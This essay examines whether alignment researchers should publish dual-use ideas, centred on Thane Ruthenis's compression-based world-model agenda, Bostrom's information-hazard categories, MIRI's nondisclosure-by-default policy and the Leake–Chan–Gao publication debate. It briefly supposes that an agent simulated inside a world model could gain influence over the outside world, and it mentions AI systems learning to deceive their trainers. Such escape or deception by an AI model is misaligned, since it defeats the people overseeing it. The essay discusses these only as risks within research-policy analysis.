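# Sharing Compression and World-Model Ideas in Alignment Research: Dual-Use Risk and Disclosure

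## Compression, world models and information hazards

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, or to keep them safe where they might not. Some of their ideas could also make AI systems more capable, and a researcher who has such an idea must decide whom to tell. Thane Ruthenis, who works on "agent foundations" (the theory of systems that pursue goals), faced that decision in September 2025. On 22 September Ruthenis posted *Research Agenda* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, and added details in four more posts over the next four days. The agenda is a plan for "synthesizing standalone world-models", and it depends on compressing data extremely well.

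Ruthenis also offered $5 to $100, from a pool of $500, to anyone who found an important flaw in the agenda's plan or supplied useful information, such as a relevant paper or an original thought. In a footnote to the offer for information, Ruthenis suggested sending anything that might be dangerous to spread by private message, giving the example that "specific ideas about sufficiently powerful compression algorithms are obviously dual-use". Ruthenis was firmer in the comments, writing that nobody should openly publish detailed sketches of such algorithms.

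The plan and the request for improvements were both public, but the best improvements were supposed to stay private. The case for treating compression as a sensitive subject depends on what the agenda would use it for.

### A world model without an agent

Ruthenis assumes, pessimistically, that aligning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) takes more research than the few competent people can finish in time. The agenda therefore sets that problem aside and aims for a tool powerful enough to get humanity out of the difficulty another way. The tool is a world model, a representation that predicts how part of the world behaves. It would contain no agent, so nothing in it would have goals or choose actions.

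People would use the model by reading it. Ruthenis compares this to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which is hard but requires no philosophical breakthrough. Readers would be looking for knowledge nobody has yet: how to interpret neural networks completely, raise the intelligence of adults, upload a human mind to a computer, or solve alignment itself. The model would need a clear hierarchy so that readers could find the relevant part without reading everything. It would also have to be safe to run. A model that simulates people or other agents in enough detail might give one of them a way to influence the outside world, which Ruthenis lists among the main failures to prevent.

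Ruthenis optimistically expects the research to take three to five years. A small group would do the theory, perhaps followed by a larger engineering effort to turn it into a method that demonstrably works. Commenters doubted that the plan was feasible at all.

### Why prediction is compression

Lossless compression stores data in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. It works by giving short codes to likely outcomes and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code length for an outcome of probability p is −log₂ p bits. A fair coin toss takes 1 bit, an outcome with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. A program that predicts well usually gives a high probability to what comes next, so its compressed files are short.

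Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns any predictor into a compressor that comes within a couple of bits of the ideal length for a whole file. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes the procedure. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible next symbol, each as wide as that symbol's predicted probability. It keeps the slice for the symbol that actually occurs, divides that slice the same way, and repeats this to the end of the file. If the first symbol had a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/4, the remaining slice is 1/8 wide, and about three binary digits are enough to identify it, one for the first symbol and two for the next. The decoder runs the same predictor, reconstructs the same slices and recovers the symbols.

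Language models fit this scheme directly, because what they compute at each step is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For a text of n tokens, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the compressed size as approximately

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) bits.

The same sum is the model's cross-entropy loss on that text, which developers reduce when they train a language model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) therefore concludes that current training methods already use a maximum-compression objective.

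A model that needs an average of 3 bits per token can compress a text of a million tokens to 3 million bits, or 375 kB. A better model that needs 2.5 bits per token can compress it to 312.5 kB. Researchers often report the same improvement as a fall in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which equals 2 raised to the number of bits per token. Here perplexity falls from 8 to about 5.7. A perplexity of 8 corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Saving half a bit per token means that the typical probability assigned to the correct token has risen by about 41 percent.

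The equivalence also holds in reverse, because every lossless compressor implicitly defines a probability model of its data, as *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) points out. A program that stores a file in L bits implicitly assigns it probability 2 to the power −L. A better text compressor is therefore also a better text predictor, whatever its inventor intended, though one that runs too slowly is only of theoretical interest. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large body of data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats compression as a measure of model capability.

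### The shortest description that people can read

Recovering a compressed text requires the predictor as well as the compressed file. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) therefore defines the total description length as the bits that specify the model plus the bits that encode the data with its help. A language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB. If it saves half a bit per token compared with a much smaller predictor, it saves only 62.5 kB over a million tokens, far less than its own size. Over a trillion tokens it saves 62.5 GB, which more than makes up for its size.

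Ruthenis wants to minimize this total, measuring the model's size by the length of its definition in a language that people can already read, such as Python. A neural network's definition is long because it has to list every parameter separately. A hierarchy of concepts, each defined briefly in terms of earlier ones, could be much shorter. The compression process might still do best with an alien notation of its own, but it would have to define that notation in Python first, and Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps that a patient reader can follow.

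All this works only if the world has such a structure. Ruthenis thinks the human mind is evidence that it does. People understand a body in terms of organs and cells, or an economy in terms of firms and governments, and each step is small enough to fit in working memory.

Shortening a description can reveal concepts. Suppose that two variables take 10 bits each to describe and share 4 bits of information. Describing them separately takes 20 bits. Moving the shared information into a third variable reduces the total to 6 + 6 + 4 = 16. The third variable is a candidate for a concept. In a shop's stock list, for example, whatever all the toy cars have in common would move into a single entry for toy cars. Repeating the step on the new variables produces higher-level ones. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4*, Ruthenis adds that compressing the past should also help to predict the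 future, because if simple rules generated long stretches of the past, some of those rules are probably still in operation.

Ruthenis divides the compression task into three subproblems. One of these, *abstraction-learning*, means finding a concept when the relevant variables are already known. For example, given the molecules of a cell or the people of a nation, the task is to find the function that maps them to the cell or the nation. The proposed method sorts information into what is unique to one variable, what several variables share, and what appears only in several variables together. Whether two coin tosses came out the same is information of the last kind, since neither toss alone reveals it. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed and the problem highly tractable.

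*Truesight* is the ability to recognize a familiar thing when its representation changes. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* takes its main example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. It remains the same glider even though the cells that make it up change. Such cases are common in ordinary data. A newspaper's front page refers to different events every day, and a single event can reach someone as a sight, a video or a news article. Ruthenis proposes trying successive transformations of the data until a known pattern appears, using the concepts already found to guess which transformations are worth trying. For instance, someone who has spotted a dog has reason to look for its owner nearby. Ruthenis had an informal account of this but no mathematical formulation that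 seemed satisfactory.

*Dataset-assembly* is a problem because abstraction-learning requires many samples of the same structure, and collecting those samples requires truesight, which works only with concepts already learned. According to *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, a solution would have to determine which variables to consider, which samples of them, and which functions of them. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for this and, as part of the bounty, asked readers for heuristics that would solve the subproblem.

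That request makes the footnote awkward to apply. A very good heuristic for assembling datasets would be a component of a powerful compression algorithm, which Ruthenis wanted people to send privately. Contributors had to judge for themselves whether an answer was good enough to send privately instead of posting.

### World models, agents and dual use

The term "world model" is older than the agenda, and most people use it to mean something else. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in which they test actions before taking them. They write that the term now means an AI system that keeps a working representation of an environment and predicts how actions will change it. But usage still varies. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026),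 in *Agentic World Modeling*, observe that a computer vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. Ruthenis would judge one by the length of its description and by whether people can read it.

These usages all separate predicting from acting. Chu and colleagues describe a world model as taking a state and an action and predicting the next state, whereas an agent takes a goal and its observations and selects an action. The agenda relies on this separation because it proposes to build the predictor without the agent. But Chu and colleagues also measure a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it lets an agent make. Someone building an agent would therefore want a good predictor, and may not share the purpose for which it was made. One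 reader of the agenda made this point to Ruthenis, who agreed.

An idea of this sort is *dual-use* because it can help both with alignment and with building more powerful, possibly unsafe AI. (The phrase often refers to civilian and military uses. Zhang and colleagues call world models dual use mainly because these models could make capable autonomous systems cheap enough for less wealthy militaries.) A *capability externality* is a gain in AI capabilities that results from work meant to improve safety. If an alignment researcher publishes a method for learning abstractions, and a company uses it to train a stronger language model on the same data, the improvement is a capability externality of the research. A dual-use idea may never produce one, for instance because it doesn't work in practice or because nobody with a large computing budget notices it.

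### Information hazards

The harm in such a case would come from true information. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition is broad enough to cover both the blueprint of a nuclear weapon and the ending of a film that somebody has not yet seen.

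Many people on the alignment forums wanted to distinguish those two cases. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* proposed reserving "infohazard" for information that people would rather not learn for their own sake, such as a spoiler. A cheap recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials is different, because it might well benefit the person who learns it, while society would much prefer that nobody knew it. After some discussion, the post settled on "exfohazard" for information that endangers others if it spreads. One commenter objected that biodefence specialists already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense. Both words are still used, and every exfohazard is an information hazard as Bostrom defines it. The footnote in the agenda uses "exfohazard", which fits because reading about a compression algorithm does not harm the reader.

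Bostrom also distinguishes the forms in which hazardous information travels, and three of them bear on compression research.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. For compression, the equivalent would be working code for a new algorithm, with the settings that make it run well on a large body of text. A company could use the code and settings within days.

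An *idea hazard* is a risk that comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb by nuclear fission, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. One paragraph explaining how to solve truesight and dataset-assembly together could be an idea hazard, even if its author had written no code. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. If someone announced that an undisclosed method had reached 2.5 bits per token, where the best known methods needed 3, competitors would learn that the search was worth the money.

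An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. A person looking for ways to do harm has too many possibilities to examine, so a shorter list helps them. A post that picked out one neglected paper on compression from the 1990s and explained why it was the missing piece would be an attention hazard. Warnings can have this effect too, and Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to conceal an idea suggest to others that it is valuable. The agenda's footnote could in principle be an attention hazard, since it identifies the dangerous part of the plan. In practice it can't have revealed much, because AI companies were already training their models to compress.

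A precaution that works against one of these hazards can fail against another. Keeping code private limits a data hazard, but it does nothing about an idea hazard if the accompanying paper explains the principle. With an attention hazard, the information is already public, so the author can only avoid drawing attention to it.

In Bostrom's scheme, a compression advance that made AI generally more powerful would also be a *development hazard*. He uses the term for progress in a field that creates capabilities with bad consequences, even if no particular enemy or rival exploits them. His historical example is the physics behind the atomic bomb, some of which was basic research by people who were not thinking about weapons. But he says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response, since the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm, and he warns that restrictions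 on information have often served special interests.

### Whom to tell

A researcher with a promising and possibly dangerous idea about compression has a range of choices, from complete silence to complete openness.

The most cautious option is to tell nobody. The researcher may keep developing the idea alone or drop it, which corresponds to Bostrom's suggestion of investing less in certain kinds of discovery. Telling nobody prevents other people from leaking the idea, but also from finding any mistakes in it.

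The researcher can also share ideas privately with chosen individuals. Ruthenis did this during the discussion of the agenda. A commenter who knew the field of program induction (getting computers to infer programs from examples) asked what advantage the plan had over existing work in that field. Ruthenis replied that it might be unwise to describe one's advantage in public, promised to answer by private message, and asked the commenter to report afterwards how convincing the answer was. Other readers would then learn the commenter's opinion of the answer without seeing it.

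Telling a group, such as a company's research staff or the members of a closed forum, brings in more critics at once. But the researcher no longer picks each recipient, since groups admit new members and members talk. It also puts people outside the group at a disadvantage. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses a similar problem with new ideas about how AI might do harm, which could end up in AI training data if people post them online. If such ideas went only to those well placed to act on them, researchers without ties to the major organisations would find it harder to do useful work, and the discussion would lose the knowledge that public forums collect.

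Researchers can publish part of their work by stating the problem and withholding the method, or by giving the result and withholding the code. The agenda is itself partly published, with its aims and subproblems public and its most sensitive details reserved for private messages. Companies make similar choices. When Pachocki released OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity in November 2026, he acknowledged that they showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Withholding part of the work protects more when that part is hard to reconstruct, and the author may misjudge how hard it is.

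Full publication lets anyone check, use or improve the idea. The agenda's public posts drew some useful criticism. In reply to *Part 4*, a commenter objected that if the basic laws of physics are simple, then those laws and a starting state already generate all of history, so higher-level concepts save no bits. Ruthenis first resisted, then conceded that the objection defeated the original argument, worked out a replacement and offered the commenter $20. A private circle might have produced the same objection, but only if it had included that commenter.

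Researchers who withhold an idea can still share it later, but they can hardly ever take it back once they have shared it. Alignment researchers take four positions on what follows from this. Some favour privacy by default and think researchers should keep ideas that might advance capabilities to themselves unless they have a specific reason to release them. Others favour publication by default and would require a specific reason for secrecy, because they think alignment needs open criticism and collaboration more than it needs protection from its own discoveries. A third group rejects any general default and would weigh what each idea offers alignment against what it adds to capabilities. A fourth thinks researchers should first show the idea to a few people whose judgement and discretion they trust, and decide with their help how much further to share it.

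## The case for keeping ideas private by default

Researchers can rarely take back an idea once they have shared it, so those in doubt have a reason to wait, though waiting has drawbacks too. The most developed argument for waiting anyway comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that turned to alignment around 2003. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its research.

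### MIRI's policy and its reasons

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, and other staff explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI's research had become "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Whoever wanted to release a result had to justify doing so, even if nobody had shown that the result was dangerous.

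This research had something in common with Ruthenis's agenda. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains neural networks. Soares called the broader aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but students today can learn coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

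One of Soares's main reasons for the policy was that the danger of deconfusion research is hard to assess. A researcher can test whether a new result speeds up existing software, but predicting what other people will derive from it five or ten years later is much harder. Soares concluded that MIRI should delay releases, possibly for a very long time, while it worked out what an insight could lead to.

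Soares also thought that secrecy would help people have insights in the first place. He and other MIRI researchers had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. Many ideas close to alignment are like this, so a researcher who tries to have only publishable ideas leaves much of the area unexplored. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long process and general agreement. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only before telling anyone else. The evidence for this benefit comes from the researchers' own reports, and they already worried about leaks, so people without that worry would have less to gain.

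Soares didn't think outsiders would miss much in the meantime. He compared MIRI's unfinished work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, hundreds of pages of observations on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. Explaining half-formed ideas to a wide audience would also take time away from research. And by waiting, MIRI kept the choice of whom to tell, which might be the public, other closed safety groups, or only groups with a strong commitment to security. (In 2023 Soares proposed a closed network for this sort of sharing.)

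Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, judge their abilities and raise money. It would get less outside feedback, and alignment researchers elsewhere would learn less from its work. The longer it held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it. He still predicted that the policy would make MIRI's research significantly faster overall.

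MIRI made exceptions to its closed-by-default policy. Evan Hubinger agreed with the institute that his research would be public by default, because he thought collaborating with the wider field was too important to give up. In the LessWrong discussion *On MIRI's new research directions*, Ben Pace considered closed-by-default a very bad strategy for building a field of alignment research, though a sensible one for an organisation that cared only about making research progress itself. MIRI's researchers could still criticise one another's ideas in private, but a researcher who works alone and adopts the same policy has no colleagues to do this.

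### Interval arithmetic, probability theory and compression

Soares used two examples from mathematics to show that whether an alignment insight is dangerous might depend largely on the kind of insight.

Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. If a room is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres wide and between 2.9 and 3.1 metres long, its area is between 5.51 and 6.51 square metres. A computer can carry such bounds through a long calculation, so the user knows how large the error could be. Inventing this method took careful thought, but it doesn't make calculations faster. Soares wrote that if alignment insights turn out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible and encourage AI developers to adopt them.

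Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. But the theory alone can't recognize pictures of cats, and an engineer can build a program that does without thinking much about probability. A theory of alignable optimization might advance AI capabilities in a similarly indirect way. If so, Soares thought it was much less clear that MIRI would do good by publishing it.

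A general compression method looks more like probability theory. The resemblance is closer than Soares's analogy needs, because a better compressor is already a better predictor. If the method ran fast enough, a company could use it to build a stronger language model and ignore the interpretability. Two of the subproblems in Ruthenis's agenda, truesight and dataset-assembly, are also general problems of learning. The ability to recognize a familiar structure in an unfamiliar form is useful for more than alignment.

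Some parts of the agenda could still turn out like interval arithmetic, which provides useful error bounds but runs more slowly. For example, a procedure might rewrite an existing predictor as a chain of short Python definitions that makes exactly the same predictions but runs a hundred times slower. People could read the new version and learn from it, but a company that wanted a stronger product would have little use for it. However, Ruthenis expects the shortest description of the world to be readable too. If that is right, the research that makes the model readable is largely the same research that makes the compression good, and nobody can publish the first while holding back the second.

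Soares added that publishing a new theory is less risky if deep learning is already close to artificial general intelligence, because the theory is then unlikely to influence how people get there. This reasoning would apply to a compression theory that needs years of engineering before it works, but not to a technique that developers could add to their next training run.

### Leake's stronger argument

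Soares was describing one organisation's decision, and he said he wasn't trying to prove that any rational person in his position would make the same one. The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake made a much broader request in a LessWrong post, asking people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI. Leake argued that trusted alignment researchers should instead share such ideas with each other privately.

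Leake argues that building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that also does what they would want, is much harder than building just any superintelligence. Far more people are working on the easier task, with far more money and equipment. Hardly any research helps only with the harder one. Even a design for an aligned system is only a few changes away from a design for an unaligned one, and people make mistakes when they implement things. So a published finding reaches both groups, and the larger, richer group is better placed to use it.

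The next premise is that an idea's effect on alignment research matters only relative to its effect on capabilities research, because alignment has to be solved before superintelligence is built. Suppose that capabilities researchers are 10 years from superintelligence and that alignment researchers need 15 years to solve alignment. If someone publishes an idea that saves the first group 3 years and the second group 2, superintelligence will be 7 years away and a solution to alignment 13. Alignment will then be solved 6 years too late instead of 5, even though the idea helped alignment research.

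Leake also holds that alignment takes more sequential time than capabilities research, because more of its steps have to be done in order. Soares had said something similar about deconfusion, where one confusion may have to be resolved before anyone can tackle the next. Publication lets many people work on a problem at once, which helps more when the work divides easily into parts than when each step depends on the last. If everyone stopped publishing, alignment and capabilities research would both slow down, but capabilities research would slow down more. Leake accepts that alignment researchers would find it harder to succeed without communicating in public, but prefers that to the present situation.

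Leake also suggests, much less convincingly, that if alignment researchers tend to be more rational, they probably already have more of the ideas they need, so publication mostly helps the other side. Leake offers no evidence for this, and a small field with a harder problem might just as well need outside ideas most.

One of the objections Leake anticipated is that repeating an idea can do no harm if it is already public. Leake replies that an idea can be partly public, and that if it is 85 percent of the way to being fully known, people shouldn't take it to 87. This is a version of Bostrom's attention hazard. It is a good answer for a neglected paper but a poor one for something every AI company is already doing.

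Another objection is that one person's post makes hardly any difference. Leake answers that the total risk is partly the sum of many small effects, so people should ask whether their actions raise or lower it, not by how much. That works if they can tell which, but this may be the most uncertain thing about a minor idea, such as a way to group variables before compressing them. Leake's premises give a reason to suspect that a typical idea helps capabilities more than alignment, but they can't establish this for each idea.

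Leake said that no infrastructure existed for researchers to share their work privately, and advised them to keep their ideas to themselves. Leake added that anyone who found that difficult could stop thinking about AI and do something else.

Zack Davis, a regular writer on the forum, objected to this. Davis agreed that people should sometimes keep quiet about information that would make things worse, but argued that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people "can't do their best thinking under the conditions of paranoid secrecy". Davis had recently been studying the basics of deep learning and writing posts about them, and thought that both author and readers now understood the technology slightly better and would make better decisions. Davis also asked where Leake's rule would stop. Generating music by computer is capabilities research,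 though it isn't aimed at superintelligence, and some researchers build models of how primates see. Davis asked whether the rule would cover work like this, and whether it meant Alan Turing should not have published.

One commenter told Davis that those posts probably did more harm than good, and advised continuing the work but discussing it only in private messages. Leo Gao and others disputed an earlier step in the argument, replying to Leake that it is very hard to come up with ideas that help capabilities a lot.

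Davis and Soares can both be right about how secrecy affects thought, even though their claims seem opposite, because they have different conditions in mind. Soares's researchers felt freer because they could say anything to the colleagues in the room. Most of Leake's readers would have no colleagues they could talk to that way. So Davis's objection is stronger against Leake than against MIRI, if people inside MIRI really could talk to one another.

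### MIRI's experience of secrecy

Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's policy seemed useful, if only because the community would get data on its consequences. Some data now exists, and it covers the policy's drawbacks more than its benefits.

Two of the drawbacks Soares predicted, harder recruiting and harder fundraising, look modest. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, against a target of around ten. In 2020 it received about $6.4 million, most of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and decided it didn't need a formal fundraiser that winter. Secrecy may have put off some recruits and donors, but MIRI already had a reputation and large supporters. A new group with no track record would be in a weaker position.

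Research progress is harder to measure. Before MIRI announced the policy, Scott Garrabrant, who led its agent foundations work, had forecast how much progress its 2018 publications would show in each of five areas. According to MIRI's review of the year, they fell short in three areas and matched the forecast in two. But more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so outsiders could not tell whether the shortfalls reflected slow progress or secrecy. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress.

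The clearest result came two years later, when Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They had been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares didn't know whether to blame how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory, and he didn't mention secrecy as a cause.

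This counts somewhat against the prediction of a significant speed-up, since the research was slow even with the policy in place, though it might have been slower without it. No similar group was working on the same ideas in public for comparison, and most ambitious attempts to replace the foundations of a field fail whether or not anyone publishes them. Poor execution could also include a lack of outside criticism, which would make secrecy part of the explanation, but Soares didn't say so.

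Former staff have given more direct accounts of working under secrecy, and they disagree. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many colleagues had secret projects by the end of that time. Taylor recalled that researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. They were supposed to discuss their work with an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also proposed a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, but was discouraged on the grounds that discussing the subject openly might bring AI sooner.

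Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting these experiences as Taylor recalled them, but felt that the account misconstrued some of their conversations. His examples did not concern the rule about colleagues. Another commenter pointed out that people who do classified work for governments accept such rules as normal. The reply was that MIRI's rule concealed only who had a secret project, and knowing that would tell an outsider almost nothing about AI. Researchers could have been allowed to say "I'm on a secret project" without saying which one.

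Taylor had a severe mental health crisis in 2017 and thought the atmosphere at MIRI had contributed to it, including the idea that a simple blog post could help destroy the world. Taylor acknowledged in the follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had publicly disputed this explanation and attributed the crisis to other influences. One person's illness, with disputed causes, can't show how secrecy affects researchers in general. The rule about colleagues is more informative. Taylor left before the 2018 announcement, so the rule may not have lasted. But such a rule would undo the main benefit Soares claimed for the policy, that researchers could share ideas freely inside MIRI.

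*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, is a LessWrong dialogue about a small group, including Kwa and Vivek Hebbar, that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. Soares kept most of his detailed views on AI from the group because they were close to capabilities insights. Members needed his approval to share his ideas outside the team, but could share their own as they saw fit. They were there to learn his way of thinking, so they often couldn't tell whose idea something was. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation to trace where it came from, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

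Kwa thought the team had been too cautious. When its members discussed their work with Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher outside the team, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner had the conversation happened earlier. This is the best evidence in these accounts that secrecy did harm, because Kwa could identify specific criticism that came late and what it would have changed. Kwa suggested that a team like theirs could work in public until it began to produce impressive results, and only then go private.

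Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the security requirements basically reasonable and learned more during his months on the project than at any other time. Peter Barnett's feelings about the project as a whole were between Kwa's and Gillen's. All three were disappointed by how little the team had achieved, but there were several possible explanations besides the security requirements. The team had little research experience, the problem was very hard, and Soares, who had agreed only reluctantly to mentor them, met them for one week in every six.

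Soares later said that his agreement on sharing information was with Hebbar, and that he had let the team follow Hebbar's judgement rather than his own. He had tried to tell the others this but may not have succeeded. If he didn't, the team worked under a stricter rule than he, as its mentor, had intended. Careful people who aren't sure where a rule ends may say nothing, and the harm a secrecy policy does then depends on what they think the policy is.

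One member of the team later roughly estimated a 15 percent chance that Soares's way of thinking would be useful for capabilities. If it was, the chance of its spreading to capabilities researchers was perhaps 15 percent with careful handling, or 50 percent if the team talked to many people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore about 2 percent with care and 7.5 percent without, a difference of roughly five percentage points. Earlier, when the member had more confidence in the methods, they would have put the chance of usefulness at 45 percent, and care would have reduced the risk by about 16 points. The member admitted that in cases like this it is hard to tell a 10 percent chance from a 1 percent chance. Even so, the estimate shows how the case for secrecy weakens as a project fails. If a year of work produces nothing impressive, the ideas are less likely to be dangerous, and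 the team needs criticism more.

Nobody outside MIRI can check whether its secrecy prevented any harm, because any evidence that the private research would have helped AI companies is in the documents MIRI kept private. Others can at least judge published work. Much of the agent foundations team's work was public, and in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion praised the team and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI.

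By early 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication a higher priority than research. It said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that politicians and the public had become more willing to listen since ChatGPT's release. It did not give secrecy as a reason. MIRI now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it had to explain publicly why it thought the danger was so great to win support for one.

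## The case for publishing by default

Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024) drew about sixty comments on LessWrong, and most of the longer ones disagreed with its conclusion. Few of these critics wanted researchers to publish everything. They argued, roughly, that alignment researchers should publish an idea, even one that sounds powerful, unless someone has tested it and found that it makes AI systems substantially more capable.

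Publishing by default reverses MIRI's policy, because whoever wants to withhold an idea has to justify doing so. The policy's critics believed that few ideas help capabilities, that those few are hard to recognize, and that alignment research suffers badly when researchers can't read one another's work.

### Why most ideas would not help an AI company

Leo Gao sympathized with caution and thought alignment researchers should not work directly on capabilities at all. Gao's reply to Leake was about people who might help capabilities by accident. Gao considered this very hard to do, because most machine learning papers make no real progress even though their authors are trying to.

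Even if an alignment researcher has a good idea, other people still have to believe it. Capabilities researchers come across far more ideas than they can try, and most are busy promoting their own. They ignore a new one unless it comes with strong experimental evidence or the support of someone they respect. Gao concluded that a high-level idea is worth little in itself, and that the valuable part is "the knowledge of which ideas are actually correct". Suppose a company can run 20 large experiments and has a list of 1,000 plausible ideas. It would gain a great deal from learning which 20 to test, but hardly anything from one more idea.

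A commenter in a related discussion gave two examples of important work that people overlooked. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed the company's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model predictably improves with more data and computing power. But OpenAI had produced both and didn't need outsiders to convince it of their value. A lack of public interest therefore prevents an idea from being used only if the few people able to use it also lack interest.

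Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, agreed with Gao and added that the history of deep learning is full of misleading insights. Much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty, was brilliant but turned out to be basically useless. Batch normalization, a way of rescaling the numbers inside a network, worked, but arguably not for the reasons its inventors gave. Newcomers hear more about the successes than the failures, so they overrate the role of insight. They also can't easily tell what is new, because companies keep so much secret. Someone too frightened to test an idea may keep overestimating it.

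Chan made an exception for simple tricks that a researcher has confirmed by experiment, such as a better way to set a network's initial parameters or a way to get more work out of the chips that train it. Chan thought anyone with such a trick should reconsider publishing it. Chan also thought alignment researchers would seldom confirm one by accident, since those who go out of their way to test whether ideas improve capabilities should realize that they are doing capabilities work.

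Compression research doesn't fit this reasoning well. Researchers who test a new way to compress text will measure bits per token, which is also a standard measure of language model quality, whereas those who study how AI systems deceive people have no need to measure training efficiency. If Ruthenis's agenda succeeded, its ordinary experiments would supply the knowledge that Gao considered scarce. For now, the agenda consists mostly of untested ideas, which on Gao's view are of little use to a company.

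### Where Chan and Leake disagree

In a longer reply, Chan wrote that the most important belief behind the disagreement with Leake seemed to be about whether existing alignment research is useful. Leake's post gives the impression that almost none of it helps alignment more than capabilities. If Chan believed that, Chan would agree that people should stop publishing the research and might even need to stop doing it. Chan therefore asked Leake to argue directly that the research is useless, since most readers would dispute that before considering whether to publish.

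They also disagreed about how often alignment work produces capabilities insights by accident. Chan thought it had produced very few, if any, and expected research on one problem to contribute more to that problem than to a related one. Leake might have been reluctant to give examples because doing so could draw attention to them. Chan replied that a few clear examples would probably persuade the community to publish much less, and that this benefit would outweigh the harm of naming them. Alternatively, a trusted third party could check a private list of examples.

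If most of the harm comes from rare, very large insights, several harmless years are likely even if the danger is real, so a lack of examples is only weak evidence of safety. Chan anticipated this answer but wanted an explanation of why alignment researchers in particular would come across such insights.

Leake and Chan also disagreed about experiments. Leake treats progress as a product of people's own rationality and the insights they get from others. Chan thought this left out testing, which is most of capabilities research. Someone who wants a better language model can change the training method and see whether the loss falls. There is no comparable measure for checking a theory of how an AI system might learn to deceive its trainers, so alignment researchers can pursue a mistake for a long time and need other people's criticism to catch it. Chan therefore thought they probably need outside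 ideas more than capabilities researchers do, the opposite of what Leake had suggested.

This is a good argument for publishing theories of agency or deception. A compression method does have a number to check, but that number measures only how well the method predicts. Its author would have to show the resulting world model to other people to learn whether they can understand it.

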